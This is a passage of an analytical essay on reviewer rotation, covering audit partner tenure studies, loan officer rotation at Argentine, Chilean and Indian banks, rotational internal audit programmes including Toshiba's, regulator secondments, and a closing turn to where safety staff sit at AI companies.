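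Gipper and colleagues also estimate that, for the same number of hours, fees were 1.4 per cent lower in a partner's first year than in the third, or about $19,000 on a typical audit. Fees then rose through the tour. The discount appeared only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, which suggests that clients use the change of partner to bargain. A new partner therefore faces pressure over price when she depends most on the client for explanations.

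For large clients, audit firms reportedly choose the next partner up to two years ahead, and the successor shadows the outgoing partner through the audit. Partners' recorded hours are consistent with this. At larger clients, the combined hours of all partners were about 4 per cent higher in the final year of a tour than in the third, while the lead partner's own hours were about 16 per cent lower. The new lead then needed almost no extra time in the first year. At smaller clients, combined partner hours did not rise in the final year, and the new lead worked about 6 per cent more in the first year. This evidence is indirect, because the figures for all partners cover 2008 to 2011 and those for lead partners cover 2012 to 2014.

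Shadowing helps a new reviewer learn faster, but it may also weaken her fresh perspective. If the dairy inspector's successor spends her first month with the outgoing inspector, she will probably hear the excuse for the silenced alarm before she thinks to question it. A central group could preserve both the faster learning and the fresh perspective by having the newcomer read the files and write down her questions before the joint visits start.

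The drop in the outgoing partner's hours could also be a bad sign. Experience makes the work faster, and a shadowing colleague can take over some of it, but a partner who has grown comfortable with a client may also check less. Gipper and colleagues cite an earlier warning about this ambiguity from a study of planned audit hours. The steady quality measures make growing carelessness less likely, but the inspection data are too sparse to rule it out.

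### When several people change together

The drawbacks of rotation are clearer when other senior team members change along with the lead partner. Gipper and colleagues studied tours in which a new lead partner arrived with a new reviewing partner or senior manager. In the first year of these tours, the audit took about 2 per cent more hours than when the rest of the team stayed. Companies were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to announce a restatement of earlier accounts, and the new accounts were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to need restating later. A largely new team seems to find more of its predecessors' errors but miss more current ones.

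Nevertheless, American firms often let these changes coincide. New senior managers were 6.7 percentage points more likely to arrive in a lead partner's first year than in the third. EU law instead requires audit firms to rotate their most senior people gradually, as individuals rather than as a whole team. This is the same remedy as staggering the moves of an FDIC examiner in charge and a case manager, and the American figures suggest it is worth doing.

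Changing the audit firm had larger effects than rotating the partner. In a new firm's first year, fees were about 14 per cent lower than would otherwise be expected and hours about 10 per cent higher, though both gaps had mostly closed by the fifth year. New firms were about 16 percentage points more likely to report weak controls at companies whose accounts later proved wrong, which suggests that they brought a fresh view. PCAOB inspectors were also about 11 percentage points more likely to find fault with a new firm's audit, which may reflect its unfamiliarity with the company.

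These figures do not show what compulsory firm rotation would do. Only 2.3 per cent of clients changed firm in a given year, and many had a reason to. Companies about to leave an audit firm were more likely to have announced a restatement or received a report of weak controls, so some of the problems the new firm found had led to the change. A firm that knows it must leave after ten years may also behave differently from one that hopes to keep the client.

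### Partners who leave early

About 38 per cent of partner changes within a firm came before the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues separated the early changes that a retirement, promotion, office move or temporary leave could explain from those with no visible reason. PCAOB inspectors were 15.5 percentage points more likely to have found a severe audit fault in the year before an unexplained departure. There was no such pattern before the departures that could be explained.

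Firms or their clients seem to remove some weak partners before the limit. This is good for the clients, but it complicates the main result. If partners who do poor work tend to leave in their second or third year, those who reach the fifth are better than average, and their good work could hide a decline in others.

Early removal can also be a sign of capture. Arthur Andersen took a partner named Carl Bass off the Enron audit before the company collapsed, and Gipper and colleagues cite the case as an example of a client influencing who audits it. A maximum tour length does not protect against this. A minimum stay would protect against it if the firm had to record a reason for every early move and someone outside the client relationship had to approve the move. The usual argument for a minimum stay is expertise, but a minimum stay also makes it harder for a host to remove a strict reviewer.

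### More corrections around a change in China

The best-known evidence in favour of rotating partners comes from *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* by Lennox, Wu and Zhang. The paper studies China, which adopted a rotation rule the year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It uses records of audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. Outsiders normally see only the published accounts, so they cannot tell what the auditor changed.

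According to *Quality audit* (2018), an article from the international accountants' body ACCA, auditors made adjustments in 66 per cent of audits unaffected by a compulsory change of partner, compared with 77 per cent in the outgoing partner's final year and 75 per cent in the successor's first year. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them. Downward adjustments cut reported profits by 16.2 per cent on average, and upward ones added 9.8 per cent.

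The rise in the first year fits what Lennox and colleagues call a fresh perspective. The rise in the final year, while the old partner was still in charge, fits what they describe as a form of peer review, in which people report more honestly when they expect a successor. Neither reading is certain. A company might try to get doubtful figures past a friendly partner before she leaves, which would give her more to correct. A newcomer might insist on changes that someone who knew the business would consider unnecessary.

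The Chinese pattern also shows how a study can miss an effect of rotation. Comparing the old partner's last year with the new partner's first year gives 77 and 75 per cent, which might suggest that the change made no difference. Kuang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, using the one or two years on each side of a change. Gipper and colleagues' main test fits a straight line through the five years, which would be almost flat if the pattern were high at both ends and low in the middle. Their separate estimates for the first year reduce this problem, but the final year matters just as much if partners behave differently when they expect a successor.

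Differences in enforcement probably explain some of the gap too. American auditors face a high risk of lawsuits, the PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year, and investors and analysts study the accounts. If these pressures keep a partner careful in her fifth year, replacing her adds little. Tianyu Zhang told ACCA that relationships matter greatly in Chinese business and that a long one may encourage collusion, so rotation had more to correct there.

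The choice of measure also matters. The Chinese count includes corrections that a partner forces before publication. These corrections don't appear in American data because the published accounts need no restatement. American measures mainly capture errors that survive the audit and later come to light.

The Chinese evidence also gives a reason to choose successors carefully. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China raise questions about how well rotation works. A successor who is the outgoing partner's friend or protégé is a poor check on her files. Shadowing could create a milder form of this problem in the United States.

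### What steady quality under a limit can show

The American findings don't show whether companies could drop the five-year limit without harming audit quality, because every lead partner in the PCAOB sample worked under it and the study has no comparison group. Quality may have stayed steady because familiarity does little harm, or because the limit ended each relationship before the harm began. A partner who knows from the first day that she will leave may also put less effort into the friendship, so the limit could affect her behaviour in every year of the tour.

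The flat trend still weakens the case for a limit shorter than five years. If independence wore away steadily from the first year, the fourth and fifth years should look worse than the second and third, and mostly they do not. The trend is much weaker evidence about what happens in the eighth year. Gipper and colleagues similarly warn that their results do not show five years to be the best length and that a longer term might do as well at less cost.

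Evidence on tours longer than five years has to come from clients the rule doesn't cover, and it is divided. American charities and other non-profit bodies that receive federal money must have audits of their internal controls, but no law limits how long their audit partners serve. Audit firms generally rotate these partners after seven years under their own policies, though some firms have no policy. A study of these bodies by Brian Fitzgerald, Thomas Omer and Anne Thompson, which Gipper and colleagues summarise, found results consistent with clients capturing their audit partners as the partners stayed longer.

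Evidence from banks suggests the opposite. *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning* (Bhat, Desai and colleagues, 2022) uses the partner names that US bank holding companies reported confidentially to the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2019. The data include private banks, whose partners may stay for more than five years. The study examines the allowance, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Setting it requires judgement, and managers can use it to raise or lower profits. The allowance grew the longer a partner stayed, particularly at public banks and small ones. Bhat and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny from partners who know the bank better.

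That reading is plausible for small banks, which often lack experts of their own and seldom challenge an auditor's recommendations. An experienced partner there has the knowledge and influence to insist on a larger allowance. But a larger allowance is not always stricter, because managers may want to set aside too much in a good year so that they can release it in a bad one, and a lenient partner would let them. The study also leaves out banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

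Bhat and colleagues also found some evidence that individual partners affected the allowance, mainly at public banks and those audited by large firms, but not in the years after the financial crisis. Bank examiners' ratings, by contrast, depend noticeably on who leads the examination. Audit firms give their partners a common method, a second reviewer and a central office to consult, which may leave less room for personal judgement. Where a central group has standardised the work this much, replacing a reviewer brings less of a fresh look and removes less bias.

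## Loan officers under a three-year rule

Audit corrections in China rose before a compulsory change of partner, but the rise has more than one possible explanation. Records from a single bank allow a cleaner test of whether people report more honestly when they expect a successor. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, 2008) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowers at the Argentine branch of a large multinational bank, in the division that lends to small and medium businesses.

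Each borrower had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the firm's prospects every month. In this case, the borrower is the host team and the bank is the central group. The officer had two reasons to want the borrower to look good. Her expected bonus grew with the revenue from her borrowers, and a borrower in trouble suggested she had lent badly. The bank did not tie her pay to the accuracy of her ratings.

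Ratings ran from 1 (safest) to 5. Officers had to give firms in default a 4 or 5 but used their own judgement to choose between 1, 2 and 3. On average, 10 per cent of firms rated 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37 per cent of those rated 2.

### How the rule makes a test possible

Hertzberg and colleagues used the bank's policy that an officer should keep a borrower for no more than three years, because simply comparing borrowers who changed officer with those who did not would be misleading. A default often led the bank to pass the firm to a specialist. For the first two and a half years, the chance that an officer and a borrower would part in any given month was below 5 per cent. It then climbed steeply, and 58 per cent of the pairs that reached month 34 ended within three months.

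The date of this jump depends only on when the officer took on the borrower. Each officer took on borrowers at different times, so at any moment some were close to the three-year mark and others were not. A recession or a heavy workload would affect all her ratings. If her ratings changed only for borrowers near the mark, the likely cause was the expected move.

Hertzberg and colleagues defined accuracy as how well the ratings separated firms that would default within 12 months from firms that would not. To account for information that was common knowledge, they measured what an officer's rating added to the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. They could do this because Argentina's central bank kept a register of every lender's monthly ratings, and the typical firm in the study borrowed from seven banks.

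The researchers also checked the result against ratings that a computer produced from accounts, repayment history and collateral. Officers had no discretion over these ratings, and the ratings' accuracy showed no pattern around the three-year mark. Some officers stayed with the same borrower after three years, but their ratings had changed in the same way beforehand, so expecting a move was enough to change how they rated borrowers.

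### Ratings over three years

The table shows how much more likely a firm rated 2 was to default than a firm rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings.

| Time with the borrower | Difference in the chance of default |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 points |
| End of the second year | 0 points |
| End of the third year | 28 points |

By the end of the second year, an officer's rating of 2 meant no more than a rating of 1. The errors were mostly in the firms' favor. Officers rated risky firms well for the first two years and downgraded them in the third, as their move approached.

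The bank used the better information. In the last year before the expected move, its lending responded more to ratings, and a firm with an average downgrade lost roughly 5 to 9 per cent of its credit. Hertzberg and colleagues estimate that average lending still rose by 41 per cent relative to other banks. The bank probably lent more because it could now tell which borrowers were sound.

Half of all pairs ended within 18 months, and only about 300 lasted long enough to reach the jump. These pairs reached it between late 2000 and the end of 2001, when Argentina was heading towards a default on its government debt. The comparison with other banks makes it unlikely that the crisis produced the pattern, but officers had more bad news than usual to hide or reveal, so the effect may be smaller in calmer years.

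### Why officers report bad news before they leave

A failing borrower can damage an officer's reputation for lending well and for spotting trouble. If she reports the problem herself, she admits to a poor loan but shows that she was paying attention. If her successor reports it, both reputations suffer. The successor has no reason to keep quiet, because she didn't make the loan and any problem she hides now will count against her later.

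Hertzberg and colleagues could not see officers' pay, so they measured an officer's standing by how many borrowers and how much lending the bank assigned her. An officer who downgraded a firm in the six months before her expected move later managed about 15 per cent fewer firms. If her successor made the downgrade instead, she lost about two to four and a half times as much, depending on the measure and the statistical controls. Successors who downgraded a firm in their first six months had no measurable loss.

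Suppose an officer manages 20 borrowers and knows that one is in trouble. If she reports it, she will lose three borrowers, or 15 per cent. If she stays silent and a successor exposes it, she will lose nine. Suppose also that a successor would find the problem four times out of five, and that she loses nothing if nobody finds it.

| | Month 18 | Month 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a successor takes over within three months | At most 15% | 58% |
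| Chance that a successor takes over and finds the problem | 12% | 46% |
| Expected loss from hiding it | 1.1 borrowers | 4.2 borrowers |
| Loss from reporting it | 3 borrowers | 3 borrowers |

In month 18 she does better to wait, especially since the borrower may recover and she can still report the problem later. In month 34 she does better to report it. In general, reporting pays when

chance of exposure > loss from reporting ÷ loss from exposure

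which is one third in this example. If successors found only half of the hidden problems, the chance of exposure in month 34 would be 29 per cent, and hiding would pay again.

The central group can change the right-hand side of the formula by punishing concealment more heavily, as Hertzberg and colleagues suggest, or by being gentler with people who report their own mistakes. If officers lost only one borrower for reporting a mistake, they would do about as well by reporting it as by hiding it, even in month 18.

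A fixed rotation date lets officers put off reporting bad news until the date is close. Ratings were weakest between roughly the 19th and 27th months, a quarter of a full tour. Hertzberg and colleagues propose choosing the dates at random, since the threat of rotation works even if some moves don't happen. Officers could then no longer wait until the last few months to report bad news, but the threat in any one month would be weaker than it was just before the fixed date.

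Officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, and their careers did not measurably suffer when a successor exposed a problem. The bank probably already had a settled view of their ability. An organisation that gives its most sensitive reviews to its most senior people should therefore expect the threat of rotation to have less effect.

### What borrowers lose when their officer leaves

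The Argentine study measures the benefit of expecting a successor but not what is lost when one arrives. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) examines that loss at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. The bank's small loans have almost no usable collateral, so officers rely on what they learn from visiting clients. Drexler and Schoar followed 187,000 clients from 2006 to 2008 and compared each client's borrowing and repayment when the usual officer was at work with the same client's when the officer was away or had left.

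While the officer was absent, the chance that a client got a new loan in a given month fell by 1.18 percentage points, from about 6 per cent. The chance that a client who was up to date on payments would miss one rose by 0.87 points, from about 4 per cent. Each is a change of about a fifth. Clients applied less often, and the bank turned down more of those who did apply. The effects varied with the reason for the absence.

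| Reason | Notice | Reason to brief the replacement | New loans | Missed payments | Defaults among clients over 60 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | None | Yes, but usually too ill | −1.19 points | +0.95 points | No clear change |
| Maternity leave | Months | Yes | −1.03 points | +0.76 points | +8.5 points |
| Dismissal | Some | None | −1.77 points | +0.92 points | +12.3 points |
| Resignation | A few weeks | Yes | −0.67 points | +1.16 points | No clear change |

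Drexler and Schoar conclude that a departure does less harm when the bank can plan for it and the officer has a reason to pass on what she knows. Most officers who resigned had offers from other banks, and because the industry is small, a portfolio that collapsed after they left would harm their reputation. Their clients' access to credit fell least. However, only 15 officers resigned, so the difference in credit access between resignations and illnesses could easily be due to chance, and the clients of officers who resigned missed payments at least as often as the other clients.

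New loans fell almost as much when officers took maternity leave as when they fell ill, which suggests that notice alone does not transfer knowledge. The officers going on maternity leave seem to have used the time to arrange loans for their clients before they left, which may be why those clients, unlike the clients of sick officers, did not turn to other banks.

The losses after dismissals partly reflected better lending decisions. Dismissed officers had been lending to borrowers already in default, perhaps to hide earlier mistakes. Their replacements did so less, which benefited the bank but made its figures look worse.

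When officers fell ill, small borrowers and those with low credit scores lost the most access to credit. Larger borrowers and those with good scores lost much less because the bank could judge them from its written records without knowing them personally.

A scheduled rotation gives more notice than a resignation, and the officer stays with the same employer and can still answer questions. But an officer who has hidden a problem has a strong reason to leave it out of the briefing, because the successor might expose it. The successor therefore needs the full files, even with the kind of shadowing that audit firms use.

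Moving loan officers can also leave a bank with fewer specialists. *Loan Officer Specialization and Credit Defaults* (2024) found that when a reallocation of borrowers left officers less specialised by industry, defaults rose even among borrowers who had not been reallocated. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) similarly links high staff turnover to greater risk, particularly when the bank loses experience and when the turnover is among loan officers. Rotating officers between firms in the same industry would preserve some of their expertise.

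### When the effect carries over to reviewers

Reviewers do not make the loans they rate, so they start with less to hide than loan officers do, but each approval gives them something to hide. If a dairy inspector lets a silenced alarm pass in her first year, she cannot report it in her third without admitting that she missed or tolerated it. Once she has let it pass, she is in much the same position as a loan officer with a failing borrower.

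A successor can expose a reviewer's lapse only by reading her record and checking it against the plant. This was easy at the Argentine bank because every borrower had a monthly rating on a common scale. A departing examiner has much less to fear if the agency deletes files after one examination cycle, as the FDIC did for banks with satisfactory ratings, or if her successor has no time to read old files.

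The central group must also be able to trace an error to one person. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found nearly the opposite result at a partly state-owned Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The officers made one-year crop loans to small farmers, who kept no accounts and repaid in a single sum. If a loan failed after a change of officer, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected the loan.

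Officers became less careful as their move approached. Loans made in the last six months of an expected tour were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. Loans that officers expected to hand over but ended up keeping also did worse, which suggests careless lending more than a broken relationship with the borrower.

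The bank kept a record of who had repaid earlier loans, and near the end of their tours officers became less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before. They were therefore more careful about what a successor could check, while being less careful about what nobody could check. A reviewer's file should likewise record what she examined, what she concluded and why, with a name and date on each judgement, because a successor cannot test a bare "satisfactory".

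Exposure matters only if someone acts on it and the consequences are unwelcome. At the Argentine bank, exposed officers got fewer borrowers, and nearly all officers stayed long enough for that to matter. *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk* (Kecht and Schneider, 2026) shows how a good job market weakens this kind of discipline. When a US corporate borrower's credit deteriorated, the bankers who had arranged its loan were more likely to lose or leave their jobs. A moderate (one standard deviation) improvement in hiring at other banks offset 80 to 86 per cent of that effect, and banks lent more to risky borrowers at such times. A reviewer who expects a job offer from the host team similarly has little to fear from being exposed by a successor, so rotation also needs limits on later employment.

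Reviewers' errors are also harder to prove than loan officers'. A default within a year is strong evidence that a good rating was wrong, but a weak safety control may go untested for the successor's whole tour. The central group then has only two people's opinions, and the successor may simply be stricter. If it penalises the predecessor for every disagreement, reviewers will learn to raise trivial objections before they leave. At the Argentine bank, new officers rarely downgraded a firm, and Hertzberg and colleagues argue that they needed verifiable grounds to do so. A central group can apply the same standard by counting a successor's finding against the predecessor only when the file contains evidence that the problem was visible at the time.

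## Internal auditors on loan: rotational postings and secondments

Rotation is much less effective when reviewers expect to work later for the people they check, and many large companies plan for their reviewers to do so. An internal audit department tests a company's own controls, such as who can approve a payment or change a stock record, and reports to senior managers and the board. Companies often staff it with people from the business, who spend a few years there and then go back as managers. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2009 report by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, which found that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into operational management.

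In a company with a rotational audit programme, the audit department is the central group and each division it checks is a host team. A tenure limit normally ends a reviewer's ties to a host, but in these programmes the reviewer starts working for a host when the audit tour ends.

### Postings and guests

The longer kind of loan is meant to train people for management. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, distinguishes career internal auditors, who stay and rise within the department, from "management training ground" auditors, whom a company hires or transfers into audit for a fairly short time and plans to promote elsewhere. Some companies fill even the top audit job this way, for three to five years at a time. A guest auditor joins for a single project, usually because they know something the audit team doesn't, and returns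 to their usual job a few weeks later.

Suppose the dairy belongs to a food company that also owns a brewery and has an internal audit department. An engineer from the dairy might join the department for two years before moving on to run a plant. Or the department might borrow him for three weeks because it is about to audit the brewery's pasteuriser and none of its accountants has worked with one.

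Rotational postings and secondments both give the audit department operating knowledge it would need years to build. An engineer who knows that operators sometimes tape over an oversensitive alarm will check for the tape. A two-year posting also attracts ambitious people who would never choose a career in audit, and those who go on to manage plants will have seen how controls fail in other divisions. Someone who has audited a cannery's temperature logs will probably keep better logs at a dairy.

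Audited units may also cooperate more. D'Onza, Sarens and Betti surveyed 78 Italian heads of internal audit in 2014 and found that departments used as a training ground had more open and collaborative relations with the units they audited. That can be a benefit, but the heads of audit were describing their own departments, and managers have a reason to be pleasant to an auditor who may soon be a colleague. The survey results don't show whether the units trusted their auditors or had won them over.

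The longer postings reduce the department's expertise. If everyone leaves after two years and needs one year to learn the work, only half the auditors are proficient at any time. Keeping a quarter of the posts for career auditors, nearly all of whom are past their first year, raises the share to about 62 per cent. Guests avoid most of this loss because the department borrows them for what they already know, and a career auditor can supply the audit method.

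### Auditing a future boss

If the engineer audits the dairy near the end of his two years, the plant manager who reads his report may be the person he works for next. He can be lenient without lying, for example by writing that the plant is "reviewing alarm sensitivity" instead of that the operators silenced the alarm. A bank examiner may only hope for a job at the bank, but the engineer and the manager both know that company policy requires his return.

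In an experiment reported in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised…*, Rose, Rose and Norman gave 74 working internal auditors a case in which managers wanted to record revenue aggressively. The prospect of moving into senior management made the auditors less objective.

In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (2018), 79 experienced internal auditors assessed a major investment on which management disagreed with the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts and the auditors. Auditors in a department used as a training ground for future managers gave recommendations closer to what management wanted. The experiment also varied whether the auditors reported to management or to the committee. Unexpectedly, those reporting to the committee were more favourable to the investment. Auditors may have felt free to voice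 doubts to managers in private but reluctant to embarrass them in front of the board. If so, the usual remedy of having auditors report to the committee could leave the board with a softened version of their doubts.

Both experiments used written cases, with no real career at stake. Auditors with an actual job waiting could be more lenient than the participants were, or more careful because someone might discover that they had softened a report.

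### The 2015 study of company accounts

Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about how rotation might affect companies' published accounts, then tested those ideas on company data. Companies with rotational audit staffing had significantly lower financial reporting quality (less reliable accounts) than companies without it.

The interviews had also suggested measures that might compensate, and several of them did reduce the harm in the data:

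- steady leadership or supervision of the audit department
- oversight by the audit committee
- oversight and direction by management.

Two problems could produce this result. Rotating auditors are newer to the work, so they miss more, and they expect to return to the business, so they may excuse more. The third measure suggests that inexperience matters, because closer direction by managers helps beginners but is unlikely to help auditors who are too eager to please managers. The experiments isolate the second problem, because the auditors in them were working professionals and only their prospects differed. Steady supervision by career staff helps with both problems.

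Companies also choose whether to rotate their auditors. A board that cares little about audit might use the department as a training ground and also tolerate weak accounts, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of rotation. The three compensating measures make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they do not rule it out. Later research has not settled the matter. Kotb, Elbardan and Halabi (2020), in *Mapping of Internal Audit Research*, reviewed 471 papers published between 2005 and 2018 and concluded that researchers still know relatively little about what makes internal audit effective.

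### Toshiba's training ground

Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and engineering group, used its audit division to develop future executives. Its chief executive resigned in July 2015 after investigators found that the company had overstated operating profits by 151.8 billion yen ($1.22 billion) since 2008 (Smith, 2015, *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal*).

The investigators found that the audit division mainly advised Toshiba's businesses on how they were run and rarely checked whether their accounting was appropriate, according to a passage quoted in *Toshiba* (Bhattacharyya, 2015). Kotb and colleagues add that the investigators criticised the division's heavy reliance on rotational staffing, which left it short of competent people. The two faults probably reinforced each other, because an auditor who will soon run a business learns more from advising one than from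 checking its books, and is less likely to antagonise colleagues.

Toshiba's progress report, *改善状況報告書* (2016), describes the company's remedy. In September 2015 Toshiba closed the audit division and set up a new one that answers to the audit committee, which can demand or veto a change of the division's head. It also stopped using the division as a career path, which it said ended the problem of auditors staying only a limited time. The staff grew from about 40 to 59, including 13 from accounting, ten from IT and seven from legal work. Only 11 of the 59 held a professional qualification in internal auditing by July 2016, so ending the rotation did not immediately supply expertise.

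Rotation was one of many faults at Toshiba. The company's earlier analysis of the causes, *改善計画・状況報告書* (2016), lists first the pressure from successive presidents to meet profit targets that the businesses could not reach. Bhattacharyya blamed an audit committee whose three outside members knew nothing about finance and whose only full-time member was a former finance chief. Career auditors who answered to the same people might have missed just as much.

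Toshiba's audit committee had the same conflict at a higher level. Two successive finance chiefs went straight to chairing it, one in 2011 and the other in 2014. In September 2013 the president had asked the second of them to increase the artificial profit on parts that Toshiba sold to its contract manufacturers. He replied that he opposed the idea but would comply fully if the president decided on it. Nine months later he was chairing the committee. Toshiba later acknowledged that having a former finance chief as chair tended to make the audit of past accounts a self-audit.

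### The rule on recent responsibility

The profession's main safeguard against self-audit is in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which bar internal auditors from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible. The standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance (an independent opinion) on an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months. She may still advise on the activity if she first discloses the conflict. The IIA also expects the people who supervise an audit to be independent of the activity.

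When an auditor has a conflict, she must report it to the head of audit or a supervisor. If the conflict is unavoidable, the head can take her off the audit, delay it until someone else is free, narrow its scope or pay an outside firm to do it. If a conflict that could undermine the findings comes to light after the audit, the head must raise it with the managers concerned, the board or others affected.

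The 12-month presumption covers an auditor's past responsibilities, but the danger in a rotational posting comes mostly from the job he will return to. In the second year of a two-year posting, just before he goes back, the engineer could audit the dairy without triggering the presumption, provided that he was never responsible for the specific activity. The IIA's general duty to avoid conflicts of interest ought to cover this, but someone has to identify the conflict, which is harder than checking whether 12 months have passed.

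A twelve-month bar on reviewing one's own past work can also be too short. If the rule had covered audit committee chairs, it would have expired in June 2012 for the first of Toshiba's two finance chiefs. He had two more years in the chair, and profits from his time in finance were still overstated. A better test is whether the person's own decisions still affect the thing under review. Under that test, the bar may last a year for a guest auditor from the dairy, and as long as the plant's control system runs for the person who chose it.

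Rotating the head of audit raises a further problem because the head decides what to audit. Many heads come from finance and may return to it, so the chief financial officer is their former and perhaps future boss. A head who wants to spare former colleagues can leave them out of the year's audit plan, and no reviewer of the findings would notice. *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*, in FM Magazine, reports the IIA's advice that the audit committee look closely at audit coverage of the area the head came from and expects to rejoin. The IIA also advises that the committee help choose and evaluate the head, and that the head report to someone outside that area if possible.

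In the Journal of Accountancy's *Chief audit executive rotation*, Richard Chambers, then head of the IIA, said that moving from the finance chief's organisation into audit and back "undermines the appearance of objectivity". The article also describes how an audit head who wants promotion may be tempted to try to impress the audit committee. Such a head may favour audits that look impressive in the boardroom over dull ones that matter more.

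### Regulators that borrow from industry

Some regulators also borrow staff from other employers, and the secondees later return to them. Britain's Takeover Panel, which polices bids for companies, has long taken some of its staff on loan from investment banks, law firms and accounting firms. These secondees know how current deals work, but their colleagues at those firms advise on the kind of bids the Panel judges.

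A secondment involves both hiring from the industry and losing staff to it, which regulators tend to treat separately. According to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Regulators and the revolving door* (2017), fewer than a third of 63 British regulators surveyed had a policy on staff moving into the sector they regulate, and fewer still had one on hiring from it, so few can have had rules for both ends of a secondment. The committee, which advises the government on ethics, contrasted this with the civil service, whose rules on outside appointments are meant to prevent reasonable suspicion that the hope of a job has influenced an official.

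Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog urges regulators to manage 'revolving door' properly* reported that the committee recommended regulators make staff aware of conflicts of interest and advise them explicitly about the risk of bias. The *Conflict of Interests Policy* of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires staff to recognise their potential conflicts and make sure that these neither affect nor appear to affect a decision. Awareness helps with conflicts that people recognise, but a secondee who has spent ten years at a bank may sincerely think its way of doing things is the sensible way, and so have nothing to declare. Terms agreed before his arrival work even if he doesn't notice his bias.

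Outsiders can also check the terms of a secondment. Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, included capture among the risks it reviewed at the country's prudential regulator, focusing on July 2020 to November 2022. Secondments suit this kind of review because the agreement, the payroll and the list of cases are on file.

### What a secondment must settle

The same six questions apply whether a company's audit department or a regulator borrows the reviewer. In the table, "home team" means the team or firm that lends the reviewer and expects them back.

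| Question | Choice that restores the dependence | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The home team, with a bonus tied to its results | The central group, or the home team at a fixed salary that the group refunds |
| Who appraises? | A manager in the home team or in the team under review | A career member of the central group |
| Who approves findings? | The person on loan, or the home team's manager | A supervisor who has no return post |
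| What information may go back? | Whatever the person has learned | Methods and general lessons only |
| Which reviews are off limits, and for how long? | The home team, for the first 12 months | The home team and any known destination, for the whole loan |
| Is the return post fixed in advance? | No, and managers under review will choose whom to hire | Yes, or a guaranteed grade in a post that someone outside the reviewed teams will choose |

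Secondees whose bonuses rise with the home team's profits lose money when they report a fault in that team or help to pass a stricter rule. Toshiba had this problem with finance staff inside its businesses, who were judged on the results of the business whose books they kept. In October 2015 it tied their performance measures to the whole company's results instead. That change would not be enough for a regulator's secondee, because the regulator reviews the whole company. Regulators usually pay less than industry, so reimbursing the home firm for a fixed salary may be the only way to attract good people. Secondees' shares in the home firm also need attention, because their value depends on how the firm does, whoever pays the salary.

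**Appraisal.** The IIA warns against basing an auditor's appraisal mainly on the views of the managers under review, and against counting findings, which would reward trivial objections. Secondees face a further risk, because the home manager may write the annual appraisal having seen nothing of the secondee's work except its effect on the home team. The central group should write the appraisal and send the home team a version that leaves out individual reviews. It should also control the end date of the secondment, because a home team that can recall its engineer after an awkward report has as much power over him as one that writes his appraisal.

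A supervisor who approves the findings and has no post to return to in the business can restore a finding that the secondee has softened, provided that the working papers show what the secondee saw. This approval also protects a strict secondee, who can tell his future boss that the decision wasn't his if the report goes out in the central group's name. A guest auditor on a three-week loan should only explain how the equipment works and what would count as normal. Career auditors should write the findings, because the guest will be back at his regular job before the report is final.

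**Information.** The loan is partly meant to teach the engineer better habits to take home, so a ban on sharing anything he learned would defeat that purpose. He may explain to the dairy what a good temperature log looks like. He should not tell it when the next audit is due, which faults the auditors treat as minor, who complained, or what a competitor's files contain. If he is free to pass such things on, the home team has a reason to lend people who will, and he can use the information to win favor with the managers who decide his future.

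**Barred reviews.** A department with many divisions can easily keep the engineer off the dairy for the whole loan, since with ten divisions he can still work on nine. But a bar on the home team is not enough if two divisions lend to each other. If a dairy engineer audits the brewery while a brewery engineer audits the dairy, each can go easy on the other's plant and expect the same in return, like the division managers who expect to swap jobs. The department should avoid running loans in opposite directions at the same time. The bar also needs to continue after the engineer returns. For a year or so, he should not answer for the dairy on findings he helped to write, or negotiate with the auditors he has just left. The five years that American lead audit partners must stay away would be excessive here, because it would keep people out of the jobs the posting trained them for.

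An auditor on loan who knows which post they will return to has one strong conflict of interest, which can be contained by barring them from reviewing that division. If the return post is left open, they have a weaker conflict with every manager who might offer them a job, and barring them from all those managers' divisions would leave them unable to work. After a short loan, the auditor should return to their old post. This is harder after a two-year training posting, because the company wants to place people where it needs them and cannot know in advance where that will be. It can promise a grade and salary at the start, have someone outside the reviewed divisions allocate the post in the last few months, and take the auditor off any division as soon as it becomes a likely destination. Without the promise, the auditor has to win a job from the managers they review, and will be most anxious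 to please them in the final months, when they know those managers' divisions best.

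## AI companies: where safety staff sit and who might be placed beside them

Safety staff at an AI company are in much the same position as internal auditors. The company whose models they check also pays them, decides their promotions and can close their team. The leading companies have variously kept safety staff in a separate group, spread them among the teams that train models, and put safety and research under one executive. The choice matters for rotation because a reviewer who leaves a host team needs a central group to return to, and that group protects the reviewer only if the host's managers do not run it.

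### Building safety methods and approving models

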